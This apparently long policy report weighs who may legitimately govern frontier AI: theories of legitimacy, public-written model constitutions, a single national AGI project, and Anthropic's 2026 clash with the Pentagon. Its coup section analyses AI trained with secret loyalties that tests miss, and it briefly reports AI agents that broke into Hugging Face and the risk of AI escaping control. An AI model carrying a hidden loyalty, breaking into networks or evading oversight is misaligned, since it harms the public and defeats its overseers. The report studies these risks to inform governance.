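The political scientist Fritz Scharpf proposed two tests of legitimacy for the European Union in 1999. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) links them to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens can shape decisions, mainly through voting and representatives. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decisions solve people's problems. Scharpf considered both necessary, but thought the EU had to rely on output because Europeans lacked a shared identity as one people; the world as a whole has even less of a shared identity.

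For the cancer model, a decision has input legitimacy if patients, hospitals and others with a stake could influence it. It has output legitimacy if it secures most of the medical benefit while keeping criminals out of hospital computers.

Schmidt added a third test, throughput, which covers what happens between the votes and the results. Decision-makers should work efficiently, explain themselves, let people see what they are doing, listen to organised groups and answer for their mistakes. Here that would mean hearing from hospitals and drug researchers before deciding, and publishing whatever test results wouldn't help an attacker. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt argues that throughput is indispensable but can't replace the other two.

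The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by deciding for herself. Suppose a developer's managers sincerely want to release only models that do more good than harm, and get 70 decisions out of 100 right. A public agency with better tests gets 85 right. Managers who always follow the agency will also get 85 right. If they follow it only when they agree with it, they will get only 70 right, because they are still acting on their own judgement. Raz therefore thought a legitimate order should, within limits, replace a person's own weighing of reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh.

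Whether the agency has authority depends on who is being asked to obey. If another developer's staff got 90 decisions right, the agency would seem to have no authority over that developer. But even the best-informed company may need an order from outside. Anthropic argued in February that a careful company that pauses alone lets careless ones set the pace. If so, a rule that stopped everyone could help the careful company act better on its own reasons.

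Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries without being a world government. Such an institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and its conduct should match its stated procedures and goals. Outsiders also need enough information to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge whom it answers to.

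The table applies the five tests to the cancer model. The last row extends Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which they didn't design for national governments or companies.

| Test | Elected government | Developer | Expert network | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Strong for citizens, absent for foreigners | Customers and shareholders only | Members only | Indirect, through governments, some of them unelected |
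| Output | Good if it has skilled testers and acts in time | Knows the model best, but profits from releasing it | Good at finding dangers, but can't enforce a delay | Could protect every country, but may act too late |
| Throughput | Good if it gives reasons and courts can review them | Weak, because it judges its own case in private | Good if outsiders can challenge its methods | Depends on how open its meetings and records are |
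| Raz | Strong over developers that judge worse or can't safely stop alone | Weak, because outsiders can't trust it to weigh their interests | Strong on technical questions, if people can tell who the real experts are | Strong where countries can't safely stop alone |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Falls short if it ignores serious harm to foreigners | Lacks the consent of democracies, and may hide its tests | May be open, but also lacks that consent | Could pass, with the support of democracies and open records |

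The input test and Raz's test conflict most directly. A president who has just won an election by promising faster AI development might order the developer to release the model, while the government's own testers advise waiting three months. The president has the better claim under the input test, but under Raz's test the developer should follow the testers if they are better judges of such models. The order does badly on throughput if the president never heard from a hospital.

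The conflict is easier to handle once the factual part of the decision is separated from the part about values. The testers are better placed to estimate how many hospitals criminals would break into. But their training doesn't qualify them to judge how many break-ins are worth accepting for a year's progress against cancer. The president, whom voters can remove, has a better claim to decide that.

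### Voters and foreigners

A government's claim to decide weakens as decisions move further from the voters. Americans elect a president, who appoints a commerce secretary, who oversees an agency whose staff decide how many attempts a model gets at breaking into a practice network. Buchanan and Keohane point out that at some point along such a chain, the popular will has only a nominal effect. Democracies partly make up for this by requiring officials to give reasons, hear objections and defend their decisions in court.

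Those remedies work poorly when officials act in secret. A government that kept the cancer model from the public but gave it to its own hackers might never tell voters it existed. Officials have a good reason to hide methods of attacking hospitals. But Buchanan and Keohane argue that the public can correct the harm from too much openness through further debate, while it has no democratic response to secret action by unaccountable officials. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of every government programme that deploys frontier systems, in which officials could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. Voters would then at least know there was something to ask their representatives about.

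Foreigners have no vote. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and criminals could use the model against a hospital in any country. Foreign governments can ban the model, but a ban in one country wouldn't stop criminals elsewhere from attacking that country's hospitals. Buchanan and Keohane consider this neglect of outsiders a deep flaw in democracy as people usually understand it, and one reason to have international institutions.

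### Customers and bystanders

The developer's best argument is that it knows the most and can act before a dangerous ability spreads. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) takes this seriously but warns of "authority without consequence". In the cancer example, the developer would collect the revenue from drug companies, while hospitals would suffer most of the damage.

The developer can also say that its customers agreed to its terms. Consent has been central to theories of legitimacy since the seventeenth century, when John Locke argued that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. But a drug company can consent only for itself, and a patient whose operation is cancelled because of an attack has not agreed to the developer's terms.

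Like AI developers, car makers don't ask permission from everyone they put at risk, but they sell cars under safety rules that legislators made partly to protect pedestrians. The United States has no comparable federal rules for releasing frontier models. Abiri rejects the defense that a developer only sells a product and doesn't rule anyone, because the rules that developers build into their models affect what people everywhere can say and find out. Even if he is wrong, a company that exposes outsiders to danger owes them a justification.

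Companies have tried to supply that justification by copying public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts much as a court would and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks procedures like these can make individual decisions less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Buchanan and Keohane make a related criticism of the World Bank, which was highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donor countries. The same criticism applies to the board committees in the White House accord, because a company's directors answer to its shareholders.

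### Why the best experts aren't automatically in charge

Suppose every expert agreed that releasing the cancer model now would save 10,000 lives through earlier drugs and cause 1,000 deaths through attacks on hospitals. Release would save 9,000 lives on balance, but most of the deaths might occur in countries whose hospitals can afford neither the new drugs nor better security. An expert in computer networks has no special standing to make that decision for other people.

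The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people should have power over others because they know more. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he argues that reasonable citizens can doubt who those people are, so an expert's knowledge can't by itself justify forcing everyone to obey.

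Raz's test seems open to the same objection. If Norwegian testers were better at judging models than American testers, American developers would apparently have to obey Norway. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers the complaint that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and asks whether consent or community membership could create one. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that Raz's account can't convincingly explain why a democratic decision should bind people independently of its results.

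*Authority and Expertise* describes a more practical difficulty. Following experts helps only people who can recognise reliable ones. If citizens can't tell which AI testers to believe, they gain nothing from a policy of obeying any of them. If different citizens have good reason to trust different testers, no tester has authority over everybody.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund hasn't ruled out every case for rule by experts, although it too concludes that greater expertise doesn't necessarily justify greater political authority. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that what makes an institution legitimate depends partly on which communities have to accept it. Security researchers might accept a verdict because their peers had checked it, while hospitals might want a seat on the panel.

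An expert network can avoid most of these objections by reporting what it finds and leaving the decision to someone else. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack gave the public good reason to believe its account of what OpenAI's agents did, but METR would need a different kind of justification to stop OpenAI's next release.

### An agency above states

An international agency could represent the hospital patients whom American voters leave out. Buchanan and Keohane don't think the consent of states, which a treaty would obviously provide, is enough to make such an agency legitimate. A government that tyrannises its own people can't confer legitimacy by consenting, and requiring every state to agree would give tyrants a veto. Even a small democracy may join only because staying out would harm it too much. A world election wouldn't solve the problem, because there is no global public used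 to debating and deciding things together.

Buchanan and Keohane therefore give a large role to journalists, campaign groups and independent experts who can examine an agency and publicise what it does wrong. These outsiders will always know less than the agency's staff, but they can draw conclusions from how it responds to them. A sensible buyer assumes a used car is faulty if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. Buchanan and Keohane would presume that an institution lacks legitimacy if it persistently withholds the information needed to judge it. The same reasoning would count against a developer that refused to let independent testers examine the cancer model.

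Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. It also explains why that bargain would be difficult to copy. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. International organisations also seldom let companies take part directly, though companies control most of the technology. Slow decisions are another problem, because if member states took a year to agree on the cancer model, patients would lose the year it could have saved them.

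### When the public writes the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to give the public a say in how a model behaves. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and improve its own answers. The organisers asked about 1,000 Americans what those principles should be. Participants suggested more than 1,000 principles and voted on each other's suggestions. The organisers kept the principles that won broad agreement across groups with different opinions, turned them into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

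About half of the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's own. The model trained on it did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's version in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a step towards more democratic alignment. It adds that the public can debate a written list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of paid workers who rate a model's answers.

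The exercise had little lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company adopted one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the exercise showed democratic input can work, but objects that a company can be open and thoughtful about its principles without having any democratic authority to choose them. The design of the exercise supports this objection. Anthropic helped choose the method and alone decided what to do with the result. Every participant was American, and proposals that divided people dropped out, so the hardest disagreements never reached the model. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release a model at all.

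Abiri wants a legislature, regulator or other body that people already recognise as a rule-maker to adopt such constitutions. That body would publish its reasons, revise the rules regularly, and follow the public's recommendations or explain why not. A representative group of citizens could first hear from experts on opposing sides. He would reserve this process for systems that seriously affect speech, opportunities or legal decisions.

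A citizens' panel would struggle to rule on the cancer model, because much of the evidence would be secret and developers update their models constantly. But it could decide in advance how much danger to hospitals is acceptable in return for faster medical research. Testers could then check whether a model stayed within that limit.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that people with diverse perspectives repeatedly draft, test, criticise and refine the rules for sovereign models, which countries develop for their own use. It claims that a sovereign project has a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI can't have. This claim is plausible only in a democracy. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, a dictatorship couldn't give its national model a legitimacy it lacks itself.

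People may also change their minds once they see what a model does. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic consent must be continuing and revocable, and proposes ways for the public to raise problems collectively after release. Hospitals could report attacks that used the cancer model, and a regulator could withdraw it if there were too many. The regulator couldn't do that if people had already downloaded the weights, so releasing weights for download needs much firmer public agreement beforehand.

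### Whom people trust

Surveys can show whom people want to govern AI, but not who has the right to govern it. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults, in which nearly 70% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. They conclude that the public wants government to supply what markets can't. But people can want more regulation without trusting the government to do it well.

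Many Americans seem to be in that position. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults about AI in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. 58% were more worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% were more worried that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

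In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not.

Pew carried out both surveys before the incidents of 2026, and neither question offered a network of independent experts as an alternative. The questions were also about regulation in general, so they can't show whom people would want to decide about a particular model. Still, most leading frontier developers are American, so the US government has the most direct power over them, and in the typical country Pew surveyed, little more than a third of people trusted it to regulate AI.

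## Would state control of AI put too much power in too few hands?

Some Americans have proposed giving their government much more power over AI than regulating companies would. Some want it to own a large share of the companies. Others want a centralised project, which would be the only one in the country, or in an alliance, allowed to train the most advanced models. Supporters of a single project usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them, so much of the argument concerns systems more powerful than any that exist today.

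### The case for one national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, started the current debate in June 2024 with *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government effort. They might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, without a formal takeover. Aschenbrenner is skeptical of government and isn't confident that it would do this job well, but he thinks start-ups would do it worse.

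One reason for a national project is that competition could push companies to rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI largely automates its own development. Suppose the leading company gets alarming test results and wants three months to investigate. If its nearest American rival is two months behind, it would lose the lead by waiting. A national project would have no American rival, so it could take the three months if foreign competitors were more than three months behind. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve the same, because the situation might change every week, much faster than officials can write rules.

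He also argues that companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies without help from American intelligence agencies. Under the harsh security he has in mind, researchers would go through extreme vetting, work in secure government facilities under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Without such protection, a foreign government could steal a model and run it with none of the developer's precautions. This argument has held up. After the elections of November 2026, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from American companies. This is only a suspicion, but it fits RAND's finding that companies can't yet keep out the best state hackers.

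A government also has a chain of command that predates AI, while the companies have had to improvise theirs. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Aschenbrenner presumably means this episode when he says the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test.

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, if it could design new weapons, break into almost any network and direct swarms of drones. Democracies don't let private citizens own nuclear weapons, and nobody would feel safer if several companies had an arsenal each. Americans rely instead on elections, courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner would rather trust those centuries-old institutions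 than the good character of whoever runs the winning company.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a president might create such a programme without buying shares in AI companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of the supplies needed to fulfil them. A president could reserve so much computing power for the government's project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

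### Calls from the left and the right

By 2026 the demand for state control had spread well beyond people who worry about China, although its supporters wanted very different things.

In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of large AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from lists provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. By September Sanders had also floated a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent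 AI* (2026).

Others on the left want more. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying their owners. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty because a few private owners control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* is more conditional and would turn the companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if they fail financially.

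On the right, Donald Trump wanted the government to take stakes in AI companies and spoke of "almost a partnership with the American public". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes press reports that OpenAI offered 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. Asked about Sanders, Trump said they weren't that far apart on economics. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, disagreed and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax". Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other technology executives that the momentum was with people who wanted to nationalise their companies.

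R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both a government takeover and "soft" nationalisation through stakes or shared profits. It argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition does this better. It also argues that broad taxes and general regulations could address the problems that worry supporters of government control.

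Neither Sanders's bill nor Trump's stakes would create a single project. If the government owned half of five companies, they would remain separate and could still race each other. But the same commission would hold half the shares in each, and if it decided by majority vote, four members could obstruct decisions across the industry. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government little formal control over the company but a financial reason to want it to grow.

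Anyone who creates such powers should expect opponents to use them. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that once the government owns stakes, people can only dispute who exercises the power and for what purpose. If Congress passed Sanders's bill now, Trump would nominate the first commissioners.

### What disappears when there is only one project

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper identifies three ways in which a single project would concentrate power.

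Merging the projects removes rivals who could expose abuse. An engineer at a competing company knows enough to recognise a rigged safety test, and her employer benefits if she speaks up. Suppose somebody has trained a model to secretly serve one person, and each of four rival developers has a 20% chance of noticing. If they investigate independently, the chance that at least one notices is 59%. Real rivals share methods and blind spots, so the true figure would be lower. With only one project, almost everyone with the skill to notice works for the organisation that has a reason to hide the problem.

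Outsiders would also lose access to advanced AI. A company that competes for customers has to sell its best models or risk losing those customers to rivals. A single project could keep its best models for itself because its customers would have nowhere else to go. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind systems that would let people do things nobody can do today, so the loss would be much greater than having to use a worse chatbot. A newspaper might have to investigate the government using AI several generations behind the government's own.

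Finally, the project would become entangled with the executive branch. A president has limited time and would work much more closely with one project than with each of five. The project would gain access to soldiers, spies and public money, and the government would gain an AI developer that was not independent of it, so neither would be well placed to restrain the other.

A well-designed project could limit some of this damage. Many companies could adapt its models and sell them to the public, and the law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell its models to stay in business, whereas a state project would sell them because of a policy. Once the project had become very powerful, it might be able to change or ignore that policy.

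### Would it help against China and thieves?

Aschenbrenner expects a national project to win a race with China and to stop China from stealing the results. Hadshar and Davidson find that centralising could make each outcome more or less likely.

A longer lead over China would let America slow down when it mattered most. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of China, and pooling the country's computing power in a state project would extend the lead to twelve. The project could then pause for up to a year without falling behind. But China might respond by pooling its own computing power, and if that gained it seven months, the American lead would shrink to five, less than the original six. China might also try to slow the American project, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And a large state project might be bureaucratic and less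 inventive than several competing ones.

Even a long lead helps only if somebody is willing to use it to slow down. A president who had persuaded Congress to fund the project to beat China would find it awkward to announce a six-month pause. This seems the most serious objection, because Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force already defends being first as a way to deal with AI's other risks.

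The effect on theft is just as hard to predict. Suppose four projects each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year. The chance that thieves steal at least one set is about 34%. A single project with the same defences would have a 10% chance, and it could probably afford better defences. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and if spies tried hard enough to push its risk above 34%, theft would be more likely than with four projects. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate ones combined.

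Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to keep model weights away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power and its benefits are doubtful. They say they could easily be wrong, and that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

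Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of AI systems escaping human control and taking over is below 10%. Someone who put the chance at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project, if it made a takeover much less likely.

The case for keeping several projects also depends on two optimistic assumptions about government. Hadshar and Davidson think it is quite feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing between American companies, and they expect the government to provide or demand strong security for all of them. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law to do either, and the White House accord was voluntary. That weakens their case. But the same government would run the single project, so its failure to regulate the companies hardly supports giving it more to do.

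### Coups without soldiers

The worst outcome of concentrated power is that its holder keeps it permanently. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how AI could make that easier, even in an established democracy.

Anyone trying to seize or run a country has always needed soldiers, police and officials, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the troops who entered the National Assembly were reluctant to use force, and legislators voted to end martial law within about three hours.

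Rulers need many people to cooperate with them, and AI could gradually remove this check on their power. Software could take over the paperwork, planning and surveillance that now require thousands of officials. If robots and drones later took over policing and fighting, a ruler could also do without most soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. The table shows what each might look like for a president and for the head of an AI company.

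| Risk factor | Head of state | Company leader |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that are loyal to one person | Replaces officers and officials with AI that follows illegal orders | Replaces staff with AI, leaving no employee who might object or call a journalist |
| Secret loyalties that tests don't reveal | Gets trusted technicians to hide them in the models of a national project | Hides them in models that the army later buys |
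| Exclusive access to the most powerful AI | Keeps the best model inside the government and uses it against opponents | Holds back the best model and uses it for hacking, persuasion or weapons design |

A head of state is better placed to exploit the first factor, because presidents already command the armed forces and can openly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. A company leader, who controls how the company trains its models, can more easily give them a secret loyalty. Even thorough military testing might miss a loyalty that appears only in particular circumstances.

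Either kind of leader could have exclusive access to a new model. Every company has its newest model to itself for weeks or months before release. Competition limits this delay, but a model used only to speed up a company's own research might never be released.

At present, the army and AI are mostly controlled by different people. A company leader trying to seize power would have to deal with the army, and a president trying to do so would need to get suitable AI from a company. A centralised project would put both under one chain of command, removing an obstacle for any president who meant to abuse that control.

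This is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's best argument. He trusts the state partly because generals refuse illegal orders. But he says in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. AI could replace generals' subordinates too. The American constitution has lasted more than two centuries, but every president in that time needed the cooperation of many people, so its record is weaker evidence of how it would work if a president no longer needed them.

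Nobody has carried out such a coup, so all of this remains a prediction. Armies still consist mainly of people, and a plotter would need AI that reliably did as it was told, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not. However, developers are working hard to make AI more obedient, mostly for good reasons, and success would also make it more useful to a dictator. Training models to refuse illegal orders would help, as long as the person giving the orders couldn't have the models retrained.

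Officials may also lose their power to refuse orders well before soldiers do, because a tax office is easier to automate than an infantry battalion. A president who could audit every opponent and read every intercepted message without relying on civil servants would gain a great deal of power, even before robots replaced any soldiers.

### What Congress knew about the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the usual model for a national AI project. It is also a useful test case for whether democratic institutions can oversee such a project.

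Aschenbrenner slightly overstates the Manhattan Project's secrecy when he admits in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about it. Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, knew from early on. In 1944 officials also told a handful of congressional leaders because they needed help getting the money approved. But most members voted to fund the project, which cost about $2 billion, without knowing what it was for.

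Harry Truman's experience shows that formal authority can mean little when officials keep secrets. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in military spending. In 1943 he asked about a huge plant in Washington State, which turned out to be for making plutonium, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the inquiry. Nobody told him about the project even after he succeeded Wallace as vice president. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president and less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

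The project's own scientists had trouble reaching Truman too. In July 1945 about 70 of them signed a petition asking him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender on publicly announced terms. They sent it up the chain of command, but it apparently never reached him.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy left Truman, the future president, less informed about the bomb than Soviet intelligence was. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, was passing details to the Soviet Union before Truman's first briefing.

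The United States was fighting a world war, and most Americans would probably have accepted the need for secrecy. Congress also took back control fairly quickly, with a 1946 law that gave atomic energy to a civilian commission and created a congressional committee to oversee it. But powerful AI might help a president spy on senators and run federal agencies without their staff, which the bomb couldn't do, so a few years without oversight could do more lasting damage.

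To avoid repeating the mistake, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the officials in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a board with legal power to block new training runs, and a protected channel for staff who disagree, which is roughly what the petitioners of 1945 lacked.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, criticizes the secrecy itself in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If only a small group knows what the most advanced system can do, outside researchers who might have found its flaws never get the chance to look. The group's members are busy, share many assumptions, and work for people who want to continue development. The same group also decides what goals the system has and whom it obeys, before anybody else can object.

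This argument also applies to secret training by a company, but a government can enforce secrecy more strictly. A company can fire an employee who talks to a journalist or sue her for breach of contract, while a government can classify the information and send her to prison. The monitoring Aschenbrenner wants as a defence against spies would also make it harder for an honest employee to report abuse.

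Security and openness conflict less than this suggests, because a project doesn't have to keep everything secret. It has to protect the weights and the most valuable training methods from theft, but it could still publish what its models can do, what rules they follow and how they perform in safety tests, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Withholding the rest would keep information from voters more than it would protect the project from spies.

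### Would private owners be any safer?

Supporters of state control can reply that the alternative also concentrates power. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* rejects Sanders's remedy but agrees with him that the most urgent danger of AI is the concentration of power, wealth and control among technology oligarchs. The objections to a single project are much weaker if a handful of companies can hold back their best models, hide what they know and buy political influence. If those companies eventually became one, its unelected owner would have a monopoly anyway.

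Rising training costs are one reason to expect fewer companies at the frontier of AI. Suppose staying at the frontier costs each company $100 billion a year, and customers spend $250 billion a year on frontier models. Two companies that split the market equally would each take in $125 billion and make a profit. A third would reduce each company's share to about $83 billion, which is less than its costs, so it would stay out. If customers spent only $150 billion, only one company could make a profit. Higher costs therefore lead to fewer projects, but they lead to a single one only if total revenue is less than double the cost of running one. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

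A company might instead use its AI to speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk seriously but think the government could prevent it, for example by making the leader sell rivals access to models almost as good as its best. The government would have to act early, since a company with an unbeatable lead might be able to defy it. In late 2026 the leading American companies were still a few months apart, so the government had time to act, though nobody can say how much.

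The government might also centralise for national security, as Aschenbrenner predicts. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that electricity, steel, explosives and computing all have military uses, and the government mostly just buys them. Aschenbrenner would say that superintelligence is more like a nuclear weapon than steel. It is hard to know in advance which comparison is right, but the government doesn't need to own a technology to control its most dangerous uses. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the government could rely on defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

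Another reply is that the US Constitution restrains officials more than company executives. The government can't punish Americans for their opinions, and a court can order it to stop if it tries. Courts usually won't stop a company from banning a customer for his opinions. Voters can replace a president after four years, but some technology founders hold so many voting shares that nobody can remove them. If a president and a chief executive were equally likely to abuse advanced AI, these restraints would be a good reason to give it to the president.

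But a company is also subject to the government. Legislators can tax it, regulate it or break it up, and the police can arrest its managers. When a government breaks the law, the courts depend on other officials to carry out their orders, and a president could replace those officials with AI. Constitutional checks are therefore a strong argument for state control while people do the government's work, but they would be a much weaker one if AI replaced those people.

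If AI companies stay separate from the state, a president who wants an AI that will follow any order has to persuade a company to build it. That is one more check on the president's power, but only if the company can refuse.

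## Should an AI company be able to refuse its government?

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The government responded by trying to end all the company's federal business and much of its private business.

### Two uses that Anthropic wouldn't allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, for example, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making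 the decision. These limits were only written terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't switch the model off.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that legislators didn't foresee when they wrote existing laws. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

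On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

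Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

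The two sides still dispute some of the facts. In November Michael said Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's court order describes only two remaining restrictions. Michael has also said Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

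Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic objected to a particular military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government had evidence that Anthropic claimed a potential operation would break its terms. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

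### What other developers did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". But in July OpenAI said its defence contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

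If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that closely resemble those it punished Anthropic for keeping. The limits may differ in important details, such as who decides what counts as "directing" a weapon. OpenAI also says companies should help inform such decisions and not make them alone. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

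### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because a different court reviews each kind of designation. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

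The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government couldn't defend this claim in court, since Anthropic has no access to a model once the military is using it. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but offered no evidence that the company planned to. Lin concluded that the difference between Anthropic and other suppliers was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic after their public argument.

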